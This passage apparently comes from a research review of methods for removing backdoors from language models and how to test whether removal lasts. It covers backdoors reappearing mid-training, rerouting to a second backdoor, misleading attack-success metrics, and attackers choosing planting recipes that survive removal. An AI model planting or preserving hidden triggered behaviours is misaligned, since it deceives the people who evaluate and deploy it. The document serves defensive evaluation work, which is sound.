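The result also complicates the replication team's conclusion that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the original study implied. The conclusion holds for the visible behavior, which training on pirate answers stopped or mostly stopped in four of the five models. But the mechanism behind that behavior survived, which supports the original study's warning that a model can look safe after training and still carry a backdoor.

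### Backdoors that return during the same training

The team also saw backdoors disappear and come back within a single run of removal training, with no change in the data, which they call backdoor return. To see how common it was, they took each of the three Llama 70B models at six stages of its backdoor training, from 100 steps to the end, and trained all 18 versions on ordinary answers. In several of these runs, the backdoor disappeared and came back.

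The team does not know why the backdoor sometimes came back during training. The training loss jumped in some of these cases, which might be a sign of an unstable run, but not in others. The backdoor also came back at lower learning rates, so instability from high rates cannot be the whole explanation. This happened much less often in pirate training than in training on ordinary answers, and the team has found no way to predict or prevent it.

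An evaluator who stops training as soon as the attack success rate reaches zero could report that the backdoor was removed when a few hundred more steps would have brought it back. Measuring only at the end of training has a similar problem, because the rate might have risen again soon afterwards.

### What the treatment cost

Removal training also made the models less capable. The replication team measured performance on MMLU, 293 Math-500 problems and IFEval, which tests how exactly a model follows instructions, and described the loss as fairly substantial. Part of the IFEval loss is an artifact of pirate speech, because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word fails if it repeats the phrase as a pirate would.

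The team attributes much of the remaining damage to training on another model's answers, which often causes such damage. They expect that further training could restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. This is possible, but their experiment with normal speech gives reason for doubt, because training to restore ability would probably also use ordinary, non-pirate answers.

The related note on learning rates did test such a repair. After removal training at a high learning rate, about 40 examples were often enough to restore most of the lost performance. According to the note, this suggests that the training had only shallowly suppressed the model's abilities. If high-rate training can suppress mathematics this way, it can presumably do the same to a backdoor, so a low attack success rate afterward needs a follow-up test.

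### Planting a second backdoor to displace the first

The replication's treatments were deliberately crude. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues published a study of a more targeted method for defenders who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

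The 115 experiments used Qwen3-8B models that operate software tools. Each experiment paired an original backdoor with a defensive one that had a different trigger and action. The next table shows the state of the original backdoor after the first step, before the defender unlearned the defensive one.

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
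| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Fully persistent | 15 |
| No result, because the defensive backdoor did not take hold | 15 |

The reported erasure rate of about 56 percent therefore applies to the 100 experiments in which the defensive backdoor worked. The researchers judged erasure by behavior, counting a backdoor as erased if the original trigger set off the original action at most 5 percent of the time and did not clearly set off the new one. They did not try to restore the erased backdoors, so some may only be suppressed.

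In the rerouted cases, the model still recognized the original trigger but no longer took the original action. Sometimes it took the second backdoor's action instead. The researchers had also trained models to name a trigger and then decline to act, but the rerouted cases are better evidence that recognition and action are separate. They also show a weakness in the attack success rate, which counts only the original action. A model that now responds to the trigger by deleting a file instead of transferring money would score zero.

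Rerouting was related to the type of trigger, which could be a place, a language, an internet address or a formal style. When both backdoors used the same type, the original never fully persisted. The researchers had given all triggers of one type the same recognition phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", and the second backdoor seems to have taken over the link between that phrase and the action. An attacker's backdoor might not share a phrase with the defender's, so this pattern may not help in practice.

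The second step, unlearning the defensive backdoor, brought the original backdoor below 5 percent in 35 of 40 runs, but in a disproportionate number of these runs the original had already stopped persisting after the first step.

### The same backdoor from a different teacher

Huang and colleagues also found that a backdoor's durability can depend on which language model wrote the training examples, a choice nobody would notice from the finished model's behavior. They had first used Kimi-K2.5 to write the examples of the agent at work. They then took five backdoors that had survived the defensive fine-tuning especially well and planted them again with examples written by Qwen3.7-Max. Both versions worked 100 percent of the time at first. After the same defensive fine-tuning, the Kimi versions still worked between 54 and 77 percent of the time, but four of the five Qwen versions were gone.

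The researchers acknowledge that this is at most a tendency, since they tested only five backdoors with one evaluation seed. Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, because they picked the backdoors that had survived best. A backdoor that survived partly by luck would tend to do worse on a second attempt, no matter who wrote the examples.

The number of backdoors also affected how well defensive fine-tuning worked. When the researchers planted two to four at once, it erased only 36 percent of them. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports attack success rates from 23 to 95 percent after harmless fine-tuning, depending on how strongly the backdoor was established beforehand.

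### Testing removal on a single backdoored model

Ordinary answers mostly worked on the distilled 70B model whose backdoor was planted with Adam, but failed on the other four Llama models. Pirate answers worked on four of the five and failed on one. A team that tested only one model could therefore have drawn the wrong general conclusion about either method. The usual installation check would not have shown that the choice of model mattered, because all five had the same backdoor with the same initial success rate.

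A defender who downloads a suspect model doesn't know how someone planted the backdoor. The relevant result is therefore the worst one over the plausible ways of planting it. If $M$ is the clean model, $p$ a planting procedure from the set $\mathcal{P}$, and $r$ the removal method, this is

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \text{ASR}\big(r(p(M))\big)$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. A test on one model measures this for a single $p$, usually one that the researchers chose for convenience. An attacker can instead try several procedures against well-known removal methods and release the model whose backdoor survives best.

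Backdoor detectors have the same problem. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) shows that existing detectors do significantly worse when the attacker trains the backdoor more or less aggressively than the standard benchmarks do.

Testing on a single fragile backdoor can also make an elaborate method look better than it is because, as Westover and colleagues point out, almost any fine-tuning might have worked on the same model. This concern applies to NEEDLE because Kim and colleagues planted their backdoors with LoRA, which produced less persistent backdoors in the follow-up study. The two backdoors that withstood simple fine-tuning with the known trigger are the better test of NEEDLE.

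## What a credible durability test for backdoor removal would include

Qi and colleagues end their study with advice on evaluating safeguards. Developers should say which changes to the model a safeguard can withstand, and evaluators should design attacks for the particular defense. Tests should use several random seeds and safety metrics, and check for losses across a wide range of abilities. This advice also applies to backdoor removal, but a removal test needs extra steps because researchers have to plant the backdoor themselves and then find out whether any of it is left.

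The next table sets out a protocol. Steps marked "inferred" follow from failures in earlier experiments and not from a published recommendation.

| Step | False conclusion it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State the threat model and budget | The removal withstands training that nobody tried | Qi and colleagues |
| Plant several backdoors in different ways | A method works in general, when it worked on one fragile backdoor | Inferred |
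| Search over learning rate, schedule, optimizer, data, length, and LoRA or full fine-tuning | The backdoor is gone, when the retraining had poor settings | Hossain and colleagues, for safeguards |
| Design some attacks from the removal method's mechanism | All attacks fail because the standard ones do | Qi and colleagues |
| Repeat runs with new seeds | An attack that failed once will always fail | Qi and colleagues; number of runs inferred |
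| Retrain on harmless as well as hostile data | Only a saboteur could revive the backdoor | He and colleagues test both |
| Treat and retrain a never-backdoored model too | A quick relapse always means a leftover backdoor, or a slow one means removal | Unlearning research; inferred for backdoors |
| Publish full curves | A behavior absent at the last check will stay absent | Zloczower and colleagues, for safeguards |
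| Report the worst result | A good average means that no attack works | Qi and colleagues |
| Score whole answers, with and without the trigger | The model is cured, when only its wording has changed | Qi and colleagues recommend several measures; details inferred |
| Let outsiders repeat the test | The developers' own attacks were strong enough | Inferred |

### What to settle before the test

The threat model should state what the defender needs to know or have, because how well a removal works depends partly on this. Min and colleagues got their most durable purification by using the true trigger, and OrthoPurify needs a copy of the adapter from before the attack. A defender who has neither can't expect the same results.

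A testable claim about later training might be that neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning, at any learning rate, raises the attack success rate above 5 percent unless the model also loses more than a tenth of its general ability. The claim would cover up to 5,000 steps of training on up to 500 triggered examples or 10,000 unrelated ones. One successful attack within those limits would refute it. If a developer says only that the backdoor is gone, nobody can tell what result would refute the claim.

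The test backdoors should vary in the training choices that changed the outcome in earlier experiments, such as the optimizer, the number of steps, and whether LoRA or full fine-tuning was used. Some should come from people who know the removal method and try to plant something it will miss. A behavior's durability also depends on which treatment is used against it. In one set of experiments from 2026, researchers created fifteen triggered behaviors that were fairly robust to training the models to talk like pirates. The behaviors stopped when the researchers instead asked the models to talk like pirates but trained them to answer normally, so a test using only the first treatment would have suggested that the behaviors were durable.

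In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a red team plants the backdoor and a blue team tries to remove it. A durability test could add a third team that tries to bring it back. The blue team should not see all the backdoors or the planned retraining in advance, or it may fix only the weaknesses the test covers, which was a problem with TAR's original tests.

### Choosing the later training

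A failed attempt to revive a backdoor is informative only if the attempt was competent. Evaluators can check this by first running the same training recipe, with plenty of triggered examples, on a clean model. If the recipe can't plant the backdoor there, its failure on the treated model isn't evidence that the backdoor was removed.

An automated search like that of Hossain and colleagues can then look for the settings that best revive the backdoor while preserving most of the model's ability. But a search covers only the options it is given. After pirate training, researchers revived the backdoor by working out what the training had changed and reversing it, which meant teaching the model to speak normally again. A search over learning rates and optimizers would have missed this unless its datasets happened to include ordinary speech.

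Other removal methods may need different tests. For NEEDLE, a tester could measure how little ordinary training it takes to undo the edit to the weights, then check whether the backdoor returns.

Harmless training data should also vary in how closely they resemble the triggered examples. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, tested three unlearning methods with harmless text of high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten subject. Even low-relevance text restored some of the forgotten material, and closely related text generally restored more.

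Whatever data they use, evaluators should keep measuring after the attack success rate reaches zero, in case the backdoor returns later in the same run. They should also double the length of the attack, following Carlini and colleagues' check.

### The comparison with a never-backdoored model

The central measurement is a reactivation test with a never-backdoored model for comparison. Both models should get the same poisoned data, and both should first go through the removal procedure. Let $N_{90}(M)$ be the number of triggered examples that model $M$ needs before its attack success rate reaches 90 percent. The ratio to report is

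$$R = \frac{N_{90}(\text{backdoored, then treated})}{N_{90}(\text{never backdoored, then treated})}$$

The ratio should be close to 1 if the backdoor was completely removed and much smaller if it was only suppressed. Unlearning researchers already use a similar measure. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes the Anamnesis Index, which is based on how long a model takes to relearn the forgotten data. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value far below 1 means that information remains.

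In this example, two removal methods, A and B, each treat a backdoored model and a clean copy of the same model. The table gives invented numbers for how many triggered examples each model then needs to reach 90 percent.

| Model | Method A (invented) | Method B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored, untreated | 300 | 300 |
| Never backdoored, treated | 400 | 700 |
| Backdoored, treated | 40 | 350 |
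| Ratio $R$ | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Method A left a lot behind, since the backdoor came back with a tenth of the examples that a treated clean model needed to learn the behavior. Method B probably left some of the backdoor too, since relearning took 350 examples and a treated clean model needed 700. The removal would look perfect if we compared it with an untreated clean model, which needs only 300, because Method B makes any model slower to learn the behavior. The flawed-code experiment by He and colleagues has this problem, because its reference model never went through the suppression training.

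The result also depends on how finely the test measures relearning. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) counted how many passes through the forgotten data a model needed to return to a fixed error level. When that level was the original model's error, models from most unlearning methods reached it within one pass, so the count didn't distinguish the methods. Counting individual examples and plotting the attack success rate against that count would avoid this problem. The plot would also show whether the ratio differs much between 50 and 90 percent attack success.

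A ratio far below 1 is good evidence that the backdoor training left something useful behind, but it doesn't show what. The model might have kept the link between the trigger and the behavior, or only a readiness to produce the behavior, which would make any trigger easier to teach. Researchers can separate these by teaching both models the same behavior with a new trigger. If Method A's treated model needed 40 examples for the old trigger but 380 for a new one, the link itself must have survived. If it needed about 40 for both, it would mostly have kept the readiness to produce the behavior.

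Learning speed also depends on factors unrelated to a backdoor, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed by rescaling attention weights. Evaluators should therefore search for the best settings for each model separately. If the gap in learning speed disappears under those settings, it may have come from how one model stores its weights.

A ratio close to 1 is weaker evidence, because it tests only one way the backdoor could return. The pirate-trained models regained their backdoor without any triggered examples, and a test that counts triggered examples would not have detected this. Damage to the model can also raise the ratio, because a model that has trouble learning anything will relearn its backdoor slowly. The test should therefore also check that the two treated models learn a harmless new task equally fast.

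The ratio also doesn't measure how much protection the removal gives. An attacker who can write 40 triggered examples can probably write 400, so even $R = 1$ would hardly stop someone who controls the weights. The ratio matters mainly because it indicates what is left of the backdoor in the model, and a leftover backdoor might return during training not meant as an attack.

*UNO* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for image generators. The researchers made the models forget one class of pictures, then trained them on that class for 50 updates. They gave the same training to a reference model that had never seen the class. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the reference did. Results on other datasets were very different, and how well a model seemed to forget did not predict how well it resisted relearning. The researchers left out ImageNet,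 a much larger dataset, because training a reference model from scratch would have taken too many resources.

When researchers add a backdoor by fine-tuning, the original model can serve as the clean reference without any extra training. If the backdoor entered during pretraining, a clean reference requires a second pretraining run. Researchers could instead plant the same kind of backdoor in a smaller model and train a matching model without it, though the results may not hold for large models.

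### How many runs are enough?

If one random run in five restores the backdoor, an evaluator who stops at five runs will catch it only 67 percent of the time. To find the number of runs $n$ that catches it with 95 percent probability, we solve

$$1 - 0.8^n \ge 0.95$$

The smallest solution is 14. Rarer failures take many more runs, and a one-in-a-hundred failure takes 299.

We can also turn this around and ask what a clean record proves. If the backdoor never returned in $n$ independent runs, the highest rate of return that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is

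$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the backdoor returns in none of 40 runs, $p_{\max}$ is about 7 percent. At that rate, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 50 percent chance of restoring the backdoor at least once.

The formula assumes independent runs. Suppose the 40 runs used five recipes with eight seeds each, and the recipe almost entirely determined the result. The evidence would then be closer to five runs than to 40, and $p_{\max}$ for five runs is 45 percent.

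An attacker who searches for a working recipe is a bigger problem, because the 7 percent limit applies only to someone who draws a recipe at random from the same collection as the evaluator. If one recipe in a collection of 500 always restores the backdoor, an evaluator who tries 40 at random will miss it 92 percent of the time and correctly report a low failure rate. An attacker who finds that recipe can use it every time. The attacker can also use a recipe from outside the collection, as Qi and colleagues did against TAR.

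Repeating a known recipe with different seeds therefore shows how reliable it is, while a search looks for a better one. An evaluator with limited computing power should search first, then repeat the strongest recipe. The trials of an automated search can't go into the formula for $p_{\max}$, because each trial depends on the results of earlier ones.

The main result should be the worst case, since averages hide successful attacks. The average is still somewhat useful, and Hossain and colleagues report it alongside the maximum as a rough sign of how much searching an attacker would need.

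### Counting useful answers

All these calculations depend on recognizing the backdoor when it returns. A 2026 reanalysis of two removal techniques shows how easily the attack success rate can fail to detect it. The backdoor made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuse every request containing "Current Year: 2024". One of the techniques is meant to stop this by subtracting a "backdoor vector" from the model's activations at a single layer.

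On Llama 2, this cut the attack success rate by 95 percent, but the measure counted an attack as successful only if the model gave one exact sentence of apology. At the layer that seemed to work best, 69.5 percent of the answers were still refusals, worded as a slightly shorter version of the same apology.

The reanalysis had another language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and checked 280 of them by hand. It then calculated what it calls the behavioral attack success rate:

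$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{after removal}}}{G_{\text{expected}}}$$

$G_{\text{after removal}}$ is the share of good answers to triggered requests after the treatment, and $G_{\text{expected}}$ is the share expected if the trigger had no effect. For Llama 2, these were 30.5 and 65.6 percent, which gives a BASR of 53.6 percent. The BASR had been 100 percent before the treatment, so the reduction was 46 percent instead of 95. For Qwen, the reduction was 28 percent instead of 75.

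Even the 46 percent figure is generous, because it comes from the layer that gave the most good answers. A defender using the usual measure would have chosen the layer with the lowest attack success rate, which gave a tenth as many good answers. The reduction there would have been only about 5 percent.

The results of He and colleagues, who compared PEARL with gradient ascent and other methods, contain a similar case. Gradient ascent brought the exploit rate on Qwen3-4B down to 0.6 percent, the lowest of all the methods. But the model answered only 0.7 percent of the questions with a cue correctly, compared with 39.5 percent of those without one. The cue still controlled the model's behavior almost completely, even though the model no longer picked the planted option. If we use the model's accuracy without the cue as the expected share, the BASR is 98 percent, compared with 3 percent for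 PEARL on the same model.

A treatment that makes a model's answers worse in general raises the BASR, even if it removes the backdoor completely. Evaluators should also report the share of good answers without the trigger, before and after treatment. A model that does badly with and without the trigger is damaged, but if it does badly only when the trigger is present, it probably still has a backdoor.

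No single score is likely to be enough. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 between increases in StrongREJECT scores and increases on three other measures of harmfulness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025) that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparisons of unlike things or on poor measurements. At a minimum, a removal test should use the same prompts, number of attempts and scoring rule for the treated and reference models.

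### Triggers that nobody targeted

A defender with a suspect model usually doesn't know the trigger, so a removal method should also work on backdoors that it did not target. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that this sometimes happens by itself. They planted eight backdoors in each of several language models, and each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The behaviors came in pairs:

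- continuing in French or in German
- writing something positive or something negative
- writing only in capitals or only in lowercase
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"

They took the backdoored model and trained it to ignore one trigger, using ordinary web text with the trigger inserted into 1 percent of the samples. Twenty training steps were enough. They repeated this for each backdoor, always starting from the same backdoored model. As a control, they trained another copy on the same kind of text without triggers. This had no effect on the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results.

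In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the case of letters also suppressed the French one, but unlearning the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. The two backdoors with fixed sentences were the hardest to suppress by unlearning other types, and their success rates stayed near 100 percent on average.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each unlearning run changed the activations in every part of the model when a given trigger was present. This gives a list of numbers, $\bar d_i$, for run $i$. They then compared two runs by adding up the differences between their lists:

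$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \lVert \bar d_i - \bar d_j \rVert_1$$

Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) measures how differently two removal runs change a model. A run for one trigger usually removed another backdoor too when it changed the model in nearly the same way as the run aimed at that backdoor. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success rate was 0.93. This probably overstates the relationship, because every step of a run counts as a separate data point and both quantities fall together during a successful run. A defender also can't calculate CASD for an unknown backdoor, because that requires the trigger and a run that has already removed the backdoor.

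The effect could still be useful. The researchers propose that defenders plant and then unlearn their own backdoors, in the hope of also suppressing an attacker's. Huang and colleagues tried a version of this on agents, with mixed results. In Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had put language-switching backdoors into the pretraining data, unlearning one backdoor suppressed the other, so the effect isn't limited to backdoors added late in training.

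However, all eight triggers had the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. They also warn that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires very different changes. Their evidence consists of success rates and activation changes, which don't rule out that some of the suppressed backdoors might return with further training.

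A removal test should include backdoors whose triggers are unknown to the removal team and differ in form from those used to develop the method. Each backdoor should also be in its own copy of the model. If eight backdoors share one model, removing one can suppress several others, so eight apparent successes may be closer to one independent success.

### How PEARL's tests compare

PEARL is a good case for the checklist because He and colleagues tested its durability more thoroughly than most developers of removal methods test theirs. The next table covers the experiments with the model that cheats when it sees a cue.

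| Step | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Specified the data and amounts for hostile and harmless retraining |
| Different plantings | One cheating model for each of two base models |
| Search over settings | Three learning rates, no automated search |
| Attack based on the mechanism | None reported |
| Seeds | Three |
| Harmless retraining | 6,000 mathematics and programming problems |
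| Never-backdoored reference | None for this behavior |
| Full curves | Several checkpoints, up to 12,000 examples |
| Worst result | Main results use the middle learning rate |
| Scoring | Planted answers, plus accuracy with and without the cue |
| Outside testers | None reported, but code and data are public |

The scoring is the strongest part. The researchers even checked whether a model that answered correctly had still reasoned toward the planted answer. This happened in 33 percent of the cheating model's correct answers, in at most 7 percent after any of the treatments, and almost never after PEARL. The check used only 30 questions, so it could have missed a rare problem.

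The main exploit rates also come from a fairly small sample. The test used 200 questions, and the exploit rate covers only those that the model answers correctly without a cue, about 117 for PEARL on GPT-OSS-20B. An exploit rate of 2 percent therefore means two or three questions. The researchers had set aside 1,003 questions for evaluation, so they could have made this estimate more precise without further training.

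The most serious gap is that there are only two planted models. The researchers created both with the same kind of data, and GPT-OSS-20B learned to cheat through a LoRA, which tends to produce less persistent backdoors. They acknowledge part of this problem and suggest collecting cheating answers from several models to give PEARL more varied practice. The cues for suppression and testing also came from the same four families, such as a professor's opinion or a fake grading program. A test with a new kind of cue would show whether PEARL taught the model to ignore misleading cues in general.

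A tester could design an attack based on the mechanism by starting from the kind of practice PEARL provides. In these experiments, the model practiced recovering from cheating answers that broke off within the first 256 tokens. The obvious test is to retrain the model on longer answers that start to go wrong only after that point. If PEARL taught a general habit of recovering, this attack should work no better than the original retraining.

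The existing tests support the claim that PEARL often slows the return of bad behavior more than the alternatives do. For misbehavior without a trigger, PEARL also had this advantage on a third model, Qwen3-8B, with up to 30,000 examples of flawed code. The tests don't establish removal, and the paper's title refers only to durable suppression.

### An endless list of attacks and a limited budget

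A durability test can be useful without covering every possible attack, as long as its limits are known. Qi and colleagues draw a comparison with safes. A TL-15 rating covers only 15 minutes and a set of common tools, but buyers know these limits and can compare them with the burglars they expect. This is a good answer to the objection that no protocol can ever be complete, since there will always be another dataset or optimizer that a determined critic can use to reject a positive result.

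A rating for backdoor removal could work the same way. It might record that an outside team with the released weights, a full description of the method and 1,000 hours of computing on one GPU did not restore any of ten backdoors by fine-tuning. If someone later restored one with 200 hours of fine-tuning, that would show the rating to be false, but restoring one by editing the weights directly would not.

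Backdoor removal can't be rated exactly as safes are. A burglar who learns to open one safe still needs time to open the next, but anyone can copy a successful attack on a model with almost no effort. A removal method's rating should therefore carry a date and lapse when someone publishes a better attack. A safe tester can also see whether the door is open, while someone testing a real suspect model may not know the trigger and so may be unable to tell whether the backdoor is gone. For this reason, the rating can describe only how the method did on backdoors planted for the test.

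Cost is a more practical objection. Three options for each of five settings, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, give 486 recipes. Testing every recipe with 14 seeds on each of ten backdoors would take 68,040 runs, which few research groups could afford.

But testing in stages takes much less computing. For each backdoor, an automated search could make 40 attempts on the treated model and 40 on the treated clean model. If none restores the backdoor, the evaluators repeat the most promising recipe 14 times. That comes to 940 runs for ten backdoors, while Hossain and colleagues ran several thousand for their benchmark. Many runs would be short, since reviving a suppressed backdoor often takes few examples. Attacks based on the method's mechanism would add to this total. They take more thought than computing, and it makes sense to try them first, because a single success refutes the claim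 and makes the remaining runs unnecessary.

Developers who lack the resources for even this can claim only that the removal withstands harmless fine-tuning, which is mainly what a company fine-tuning on its own customer conversations needs to know. They could then leave out hostile retraining and test fine-tuning on many kinds of ordinary data instead.
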